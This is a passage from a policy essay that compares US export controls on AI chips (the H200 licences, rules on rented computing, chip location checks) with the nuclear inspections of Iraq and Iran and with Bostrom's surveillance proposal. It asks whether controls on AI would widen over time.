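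Meanwhile, the list of destinations grew. In January 2023, BIS (2023) extended the controls to Macau. In October it applied the presumption of refusal to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in one of those places, wherever the chips were going, so that Chinese firms couldn't buy through foreign subsidiaries. A further group of countries needed licences that BIS would normally grant. As the reason for these licences, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* cites reports that buyers were diverting chips through third countries, and it says the licences would make shipments more visible.

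Companies complained about the burden. One told BIS that the rules affected tens of millions of components and other items, and that someone would have to check each one. Another said that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rules, and that other firms would refuse legal exports to be safe. BIS denied that the rules were so obscure but simplified some of them.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, one of the choke points in AI chip production. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) also widened the rules on goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, sees the changes as an effort to close potential loopholes before China could adapt, and notes an exception that allowed limited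 exports to less advanced factories. A month later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to carry out new checks on whose chips they were making.

The largest expansion of the controls was never put into practice. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different access. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Earlier controls covered only chips, the equipment and knowledge for making them, and the people who helped. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters didn't have to comply with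 most of the rule until 15 May.

The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries in its second tier. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally removed the rule 18 months later, says that nobody had ever enforced it.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which effectively stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant licences. In September it extended the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, to firms at least half owned by listed companies. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce, it suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In both cases the administration relaxed a rule within months, although there was no sign that China had become less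 interested in military AI.

Trump went further in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official in January, replacing the presumption of refusal with a decision on each application. An H200 has roughly the same TPP as an H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the most restricted class. By this measure, it is much more powerful than the H20, whose sales the government had stopped in April 2025.

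Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the licences. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce the supply to the United States. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. The tariff and the protection of American supply have little to do with Chinese nuclear weapons. Although this step relaxed the controls, if any step in this history was scope creep in the strict sense, it was this one, because a national security measure now also served trade policy and raised money.

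The Commerce Department approved sales quickly. By 11 May 2026, it had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November. These included 150,000 for Tencent, which was already on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Three unnamed people told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to hurry (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

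None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found little change in July. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was encouraging companies to use Chinese processors. Around 600,000 H200s later sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, so Li's description of shipments as minimal was out of date by the autumn. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

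As of December 2026, American officials can license sales of H200 chips to China, but China lets few in and Nvidia isn't selling any there. All three have to agree to a sale, and for most of the year the American government was the most willing.

### Smuggling and renting

There seems to be no reliable public total for smuggled chips, partly because a chip exported legally from the United States may cross several borders before anyone diverts it. In the best-known case, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast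 Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips while the controls tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

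The 2023 rules were partly aimed at companies that set up servers in other countries, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, but they didn't clearly forbid ordinary rentals. BIS now maintains that the rules did forbid them, at least when a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing.

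A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That threshold is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold low because the diffusion rule would have allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

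For someone worried about superintelligence, though, the threshold is high. At half their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s can do 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's treaty would normally permit, in about a month. They could match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about three months. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their workloads, so a company could also rent chips from unconnected data centres without reaching it.

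The new rule requires many more people to make checks. A data centre's owner may need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers years after buying its chips. Exporters have to ask about a data centre's customers, including those who train models for somebody else. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier sends monthly reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

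BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", and it is one if the goal is to deny China computing power, since people can use chips remotely from anywhere. But WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. Extending a control by reinterpreting an old law is close to what Koops meant by function creep, though BIS published the change and invited comments.

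### Location checks on chips

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, backed by Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster. It would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism on exported AI chips to show whether someone has diverted them. The options include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

In the simplest version of a signal check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that no other device has. The response time shows the maximum distance between them. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. If the chip were in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the exchange would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay the answer but not make it travel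 faster.

Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. On 30 November the company announced that customers abroad who rent out its chips would have to use software that can report the chips' location.

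In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, finds two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It calls for periodic audits, which a dishonest owner could prepare for, and it gives the government a year to impose the requirement. A larger weakness is that location checks don't detect renting. A company in Beijing may be using a chip whose reported location in Malaysia is accurate. To detect this, officials must also check customers or workloads.

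Two other bills accompany it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies in allied countries, such as ASML, first through negotiation and then by American order. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the annual defence bill. None was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

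Politics explains much of the timing. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that removed a similar measure from the defence bill. In November 2026 a scandal made that kind of lobbying much harder. It concerned Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing denied. The companies still won a concession in the current Match Act, which lets firms like ASML ask for permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned this servicing.

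### Did the controls spread or shrink?

| Step | Answers that changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Macau, January 2023 | Who is watched | Wider |
| Density test and more countries, October 2023 | What is forbidden, who is watched | Wider, with an exemption for most consumer chips |
| Memory and foreign-made goods, December 2024 | What is forbidden, who is watched | Wider |
| Checks by chip factories, January 2025 | Who is watched, by what means | Wider |
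| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | What is forbidden, who is watched | Wider on paper, withdrawn unenforced |
| Blacklist extension suspended, November 2025 | Who is watched | Narrower |
| H200 licences, January 2026 | What is forbidden, by what means | Narrower |
| Rented computing, November 2026 | What is forbidden, who is watched, by what means | Wider |

One reading is that BIS widened the controls in response to evasion. When Nvidia redesigned its chips, BIS changed the test for which chips were covered. When buyers used subsidiaries and neighbouring countries, BIS extended the controls to them, and when Chinese companies rented the chips instead, it turned to data centres and their customers. The aim of denying China advanced computing stayed the same throughout, and BIS had warned in its first rules that the scope might change. On this reading, most of the expansion was follow-up enforcement,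 which anyone who melted the world's GPUs would also need.

On the other reading, the retreats matter more. The most ambitious rule never took effect, and the H200 decision reopened sales that BIS had normally refused. Companies that lost money and governments that wanted a deal both pushed back, with considerable success. The US government allowed sales of a stronger chip after three years of controls, which is evidence against the view that every control ends in a police state.

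Both readings are partly right. The limit on what China may buy has moved in both directions, while the number of people who must keep records, question customers or report shipments has mostly grown. The exceptions are a blacklist extension that lasted a few weeks and a diffusion rule that nobody enforced. Nvidia lobbied for the right to sell, but no company as powerful lobbied on behalf of a data-centre operator in Malaysia. I expect a treaty on AI would develop in a similar way, with exceptions for powerful buyers and more paperwork for everyone else.

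No step in the table set an end date for the controls. BIS set end dates for some relaxations, including temporary licences and the suspension of the blacklist extension, so the restrictions continue by default while these exceptions expire unless renewed.

The retreats are weak evidence that a pivotal act would stay narrow. Nvidia could press the government to relax the rules because the government depended on the company's success, and Congress could threaten to overrule both. A laboratory that had just destroyed every rival's chips would face no such lobby. Enforcement would also be easier in one respect, because smugglers now hide chips in a huge legal trade with China's neighbours, and a worldwide ban would leave much less trade to hide them in.

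## Iraq's nuclear programme: one air strike and the inspections that followed

Iraq's nuclear programme is a better guide to what follows an attack than the export controls are, because the United States has never attacked a Chinese chip factory. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and over the next 22 years other governments went to war with Iraq, imposed inspections, carried out more air strikes and invaded. Lessons from Iraq also changed how inspectors monitor nuclear work in most of the world.

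### The strike on Osirak

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that they don't divert nuclear material to bombs. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

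Israel tried milder measures first, in roughly the order that supporters of MAIM expect states to use against AI projects. It lobbied France and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 its agents bombed the reactor's core in a French warehouse, and assassins, presumably on Israel's orders, killed three scientists working on the project. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun to operate. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025).

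Estimates of how soon Iraq could have made enough plutonium for a bomb varied widely. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), collects several estimates of how much Osirak could have made in a year. The CIA put it at 1 kilogram, the Iraqis at 2, the French at 4 and the Israelis at 8. A very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq five years to make on the CIA's estimate and less than eight months on Israel's.

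Both figures hold only if nobody noticed the diversion. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods. France could also have stopped supplying fuel. Israel's leaders disagreed about the danger. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes a cabinet meeting in October 1980 at which the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence questioned the plan, and attributes the decision to strike largely to the force of Prime Minister Menachem Begin's personality.

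### Whether the strike bought time

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991, and many people, including President Clinton, have given Israel some of the credit. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best, argues that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and enrich uranium instead. After ten years Iraq still hadn't mastered enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, from 0.7% in nature to about 90% in a bomb.

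Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not yet solved problems common to both routes, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. He also thinks that the French or the IAEA would have caught any diversion. This argument is weaker for the end of the decade, since Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989. The strategist Richard Betts goes further in *The Osirak fallacy* and finds no evidence that the strike delayed Iraq at all.

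The fullest account, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), draws on Iraqi sources and interviews with the scientists. It concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also pushed it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before the strike, the effort had been "directionless and disorganized". Three months afterwards it had its own staff, ample money and a clear order from Saddam. The programme wasted a great deal, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In Braut-Hegghammer's view, the greater commitment mattered more than the harder route.

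Reiter gives the usual figures for the programme's growth, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures rest on two former Iraqi scientists: Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the programme, and Khidhir Hamza, whose former co-author came to think that Hamza had exaggerated his experiences. The exact numbers therefore deserve little trust. But a third scientist also remembered "unlimited resources", and none of the main accounts contradicts the claim that the programme grew.

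Iraq also hid the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, mask the heat they gave off and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing. The French technicians had left. The Independent (2021) cites a State Department assessment from soon after the attack that predicted Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

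Iraq thus did what State B does in the invented example of an AI project that spreads out after an attack, except that nobody outside Iraq knew. The strike also left intact about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel that France had delivered in 1980. The fuel was under IAEA seal, but in 1990 Iraq began a crash effort to turn it into a weapon.

Jafar expected that, without the war, he would have had enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. The strike may still have delayed Iraq overall, if its programme would otherwise have kept drifting, but no document can settle that. The evidence does show that the strike needed a second policy to have a lasting effect, and for ten years there wasn't one. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer warns that such attacks can give the outside world a false sense of security.

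### Inspectors who could go anywhere

Saddam ended that period himself by invading Kuwait in August 1990. The coalition that drove his army out of Kuwait in early 1991 also bombed his nuclear sites for weeks, but it knew little about the enrichment programme and missed large parts of it. Inspectors found and destroyed the rest.

The inspectors' authority came from UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material that could go into a nuclear weapon. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Their inspectors could destroy what they found, which ordinary safeguards inspectors can't do.

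Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. In June 1991, when inspectors tried to photograph trucks that were carrying away enrichment equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September, Iraqi officials kept a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the bomb programme. The Security Council responded by widening the inspectors' powers:

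- In August 1991 it demanded access without conditions to any site, record or vehicle, and told Iraq to stop all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.
- In October it approved long-term monitoring, with no end date.
- In 1996 it required Iraq and the countries that traded with it to report sales of goods that could serve either civilian or military purposes.

The inspectors gained wider powers because of Iraq's concealment, but their aim was still to enforce Resolution 687. By the late 1990s they had dismantled the nuclear programme, although gaps remained in Iraq's account of the programme's history.

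The governments behind the inspectors did change their aims. Under Resolution 687, the embargo on Iraqi oil was to end once Iraq disarmed. But in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to lift the sanctions, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official policy. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. This was scope creep in the strict sense, because disarming Iraq didn't require any of it. It also gave Saddam less reason to cooperate.

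In December 1998, after months of disputes over access, the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included suspected weapons sites and the headquarters of Saddam's elite troops. The bombing was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, but Iraq then kept the disarmament inspectors out for nearly four years.

Iraq readmitted the inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for weapons, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

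The invasion was by far the largest step in the sequence, and the nuclear controls it was meant to enforce had already worked. Four years without inspectors had made it easier to believe that they had failed. A government that can no longer observe a rival's AI project could make the same mistake, and MAIM gives it fewer ways to check, since there would be no inspectors to report finding nothing.

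### Looking for what nobody declared

The discoveries of 1991 embarrassed the IAEA, which had been inspecting Iraq all along. Iraqi scientists had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, the site where Osirak stood. The standard safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country, but in practice inspectors counted, sealed and filmed what the government declared and rarely looked for undeclared material.

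In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), it is meant to let the agency give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that signs has to report much more, including its uranium mines, enrichment research even where no nuclear material is present, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

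Inspectors can also take environmental samples. Enrichment equipment sheds microscopic uranium particles, which settle on walls, floors and clothes and are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the share of uranium-235 in single particles. If a plant has declared that it enriches to 5% and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60%, the government has to explain the difference.

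These powers have limits. Each state decides whether to conclude a Protocol, which binds it once in force. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard. Under rules called managed access, a government may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of certain rooms to protect trade secrets, maintain safety or withhold information that would help someone build a bomb, if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. Under the Protocol, the agency must not check the new declarations mechanically or systematically, and inspectors need the board's approval before they sample the air or water of a whole region. The powers all concern the nuclear fuel cycle and the industry that supplies it.

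| Question | Safeguards before 1991 | Iraq after 1991 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Using nuclear material for weapons | Weapons, and nearly all nuclear work | The same as before 1991, plus leaving nuclear activities off a longer declaration |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Operators of declared sites | Anyone in Iraq | Also mines, research laboratories and makers of nuclear equipment |
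| By what means? | Accounts, seals, cameras and routine visits | Surprise inspections anywhere, flights, interviews and destruction | Visits at short notice and environmental samples |
| For how long? | As long as the state stays in the NPT | Until the Security Council was satisfied | As long as the safeguards agreement lasts |
| Who decides? | The state, by joining | The Security Council | The state, by signing |

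At the end of 2024, 137 of the world's 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only a safeguards agreement, and four had neither. The IAEA (2025) carried out more than 3,000 inspections that year at over 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility.

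The extension has been slow because it needs consent. States with very little nuclear material could once sign a short form that spared them most inspections. The IAEA's board called this form a weakness in 2005 and replaced it, but by the IAEA's count 15 states still used the old one at the end of 2024. Among these cases, the Protocol is the best example of a control that widened greatly and then stopped. In nearly thirty years it has not spread beyond nuclear work, and no government had to lose a war before signing it. The need for consent is also a weakness, because a government with something to hide can decline to sign or can change its mind.

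### Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Under the 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, it applied the Protocol voluntarily and accepted further limits and monitoring. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge production for 20 years and its uranium mines for 25. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a commission of the parties could settle the matter by majority vote, so Iran could not block the visit alone. The whole procedure would take at most 24 days.

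The parts of this control had different end dates, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation hoped that a ratified Protocol would remain after the rest had lapsed. The parts did not last until those dates. According to a timeline by the broadcaster KVIA, the IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the agreed steps, President Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018, and Iran gave notice that it would stop applying the Protocol in February 2021. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment, since the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one.

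On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and later that month the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not said what happened to the enriched uranium, and the IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since.

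The attack also prevented inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June. They were due there the next day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli forces hit nuclear facilities again, eight months after the first attacks. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years. The same month, inspectors visited the undamaged power station at Bushehr. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.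 This finding reflects what inspectors can't see and is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

At the board's meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the lost monitoring meant blaming the victim. Iran says that inspectors can return to the damaged sites only after the war has permanently ended and the United States has met its other demands. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and one of the four governments demanding access had bombed the sites. Even so, Iran still has a legal duty to account for its uranium.

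Braut-Hegghammer predicted in 2011 that an attack on a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a bomb, whereas a country with little nuclear industry might give up. The Arms Control Association cites Syria, whose reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, as a country that lacked the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iran has not clearly confirmed her prediction so far. In October 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) ("Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors"). But a rebuilt plant is much easier to detect by satellite than a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel, and after 1981 the rest of the world took ten years to learn what Iraq was doing.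 Carpenter and Grufman's *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (2011) notes that Braut-Hegghammer considered Iraq unique and warned against using it to predict the effects of another attack.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

Iraq had just lost a war and needed the sanctions lifted, so it accepted inspectors who could go anywhere. Iran accepted milder inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Neither case is a model for the United States or China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, and no coalition could impose terms like those of Resolution 687 on either of them.

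Inspectors would also lose their best tool, because chips leave no residue like the uranium particles on a wall that can reveal, years later, what a machine was doing. If the owner has wiped the records and moved the hardware, inspectors could learn little from an empty data centre except that someone used a lot of electricity there. A thief could also copy a trained AI model, whereas Iran's uranium stock can't be copied and has to be physically somewhere.

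An intervention against AI would also be harder to keep narrow than one limited to nuclear work. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so inspectors can concentrate on about 1,300 facilities and leave the rest of the economy alone. AI chips serve hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories, and a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work without changing any equipment. There would also be less time, because chip factories could replace the world's whole stock of AI chips in about nine months, whereas Iraq spent ten years on its secret programme without finishing it.

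The supply of equipment is the main exception. Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and other equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia, whereas a secret AI project would have trouble finding a substitute for TSMC. That would help inspectors a good deal in the early years.

The difference in the thresholds matters more over time. A bomb needs about the same amount of uranium today as when the IAEA adopted its 25-kilogram threshold in the 1970s, so the agency could expand its inspection powers once, in 1997, and keep roughly the same rules afterwards. Under MIRI's treaty, officials would have to keep lowering the equivalent limit as algorithms improved.

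## Worldwide surveillance: Bostrom's proposal and the record since 2001

Nuclear inspectors can leave most of the economy alone because, by a lucky fact of physics, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what governments would have had to do if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks they would have had to watch everybody, and that a future invention could put the world in the same position.

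### Easy nukes

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story begins in 1933 with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In this version, Szilard sees how simple a bomb would be and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains why, and each explanation spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government closes the university departments, and the dismissed physicists try to guess what the danger was. Some guess correctly, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves.

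The government could restrict the materials instead. People can't do without metal, but the government could ban glassmaking and have the police confiscate window panes and batteries. After the first few cities were destroyed, Bostrom expects execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials, rewards for informants, raids on private homes and constant digital monitoring. This is his optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, states break up into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons.

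The authorities in the story don't want a police state. They want only to prevent nuclear explosions, but that aim leads them from physics departments to people's windows and finally to police in every home. By the standard of the five questions, all of this, including the police, is follow-up enforcement.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put one back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their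 vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The cheaper the weapon, the longer the list

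Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would stop them. The police can't tell in advance who those people are, so they would have to watch everyone able to cause the harm. The table uses a rate of exactly one in a million, and the group sizes in its first two rows are invented.

| Who could cause the harm | People to watch | Likely attackers among them | Share of attackers the police must stop so that only one succeeds |
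|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a few specialised laboratories | 10,000 | 0.01 | Usually there is nobody to stop |
| Everyone with a relevant degree | 10 million | 10 | 90% |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.99% |

As the weapon gets cheaper, the police have to watch more people and make fewer mistakes. Civilisation might survive a few failures if each attack destroys one city, but if one attack could start a pandemic that killed billions, even stopping 99.99% of attacks wouldn't be enough.

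Governments might prefer to reduce the number of people who want to attack. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon will be. The number of attacks needed to bring down civilisation could be one or a great many, and he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if the full number would have been enough and half would not. Those cases span 0.3 powers of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is 10% of a range of three powers and 5% of a range of six.

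Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category. In such a race a few powerful developers have reasons to take risks that threaten everyone, so the world mainly needs a way to restrain states, and a state's surveillance of its own citizens may not provide one. This category fits only while building a dangerous AI takes thousands of chips. If better algorithms make a home computer enough, the race becomes a case of easy nukes. That possibility is probably the strongest reason to expect that any lasting control on AI would widen.

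It is also a reason to keep dangerous things expensive. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since a cheaper method that needed a smaller site would remove one of the main barriers to making a bomb. He would also speed up protective technologies, much as Buterin later proposed. But he warns that if attack keeps its advantage over defence, these measures only delay the danger.

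### The freedom tag

To show what intensive monitoring could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose these Orwellian names on purpose. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them, and both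 machines and people monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, this comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was below 1% of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries and slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. He adds that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

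Staffing costs would depend on how often the AI raised a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, 8 billion wearers would produce 800,000 false alarms a day. If each took an officer ten minutes, about 17,000 officers could handle them in eight-hour shifts. If it flagged one in 100, the stations would need 1.7 million officers. The world's governments could afford either number, so cost seems a weak protection against such a system.

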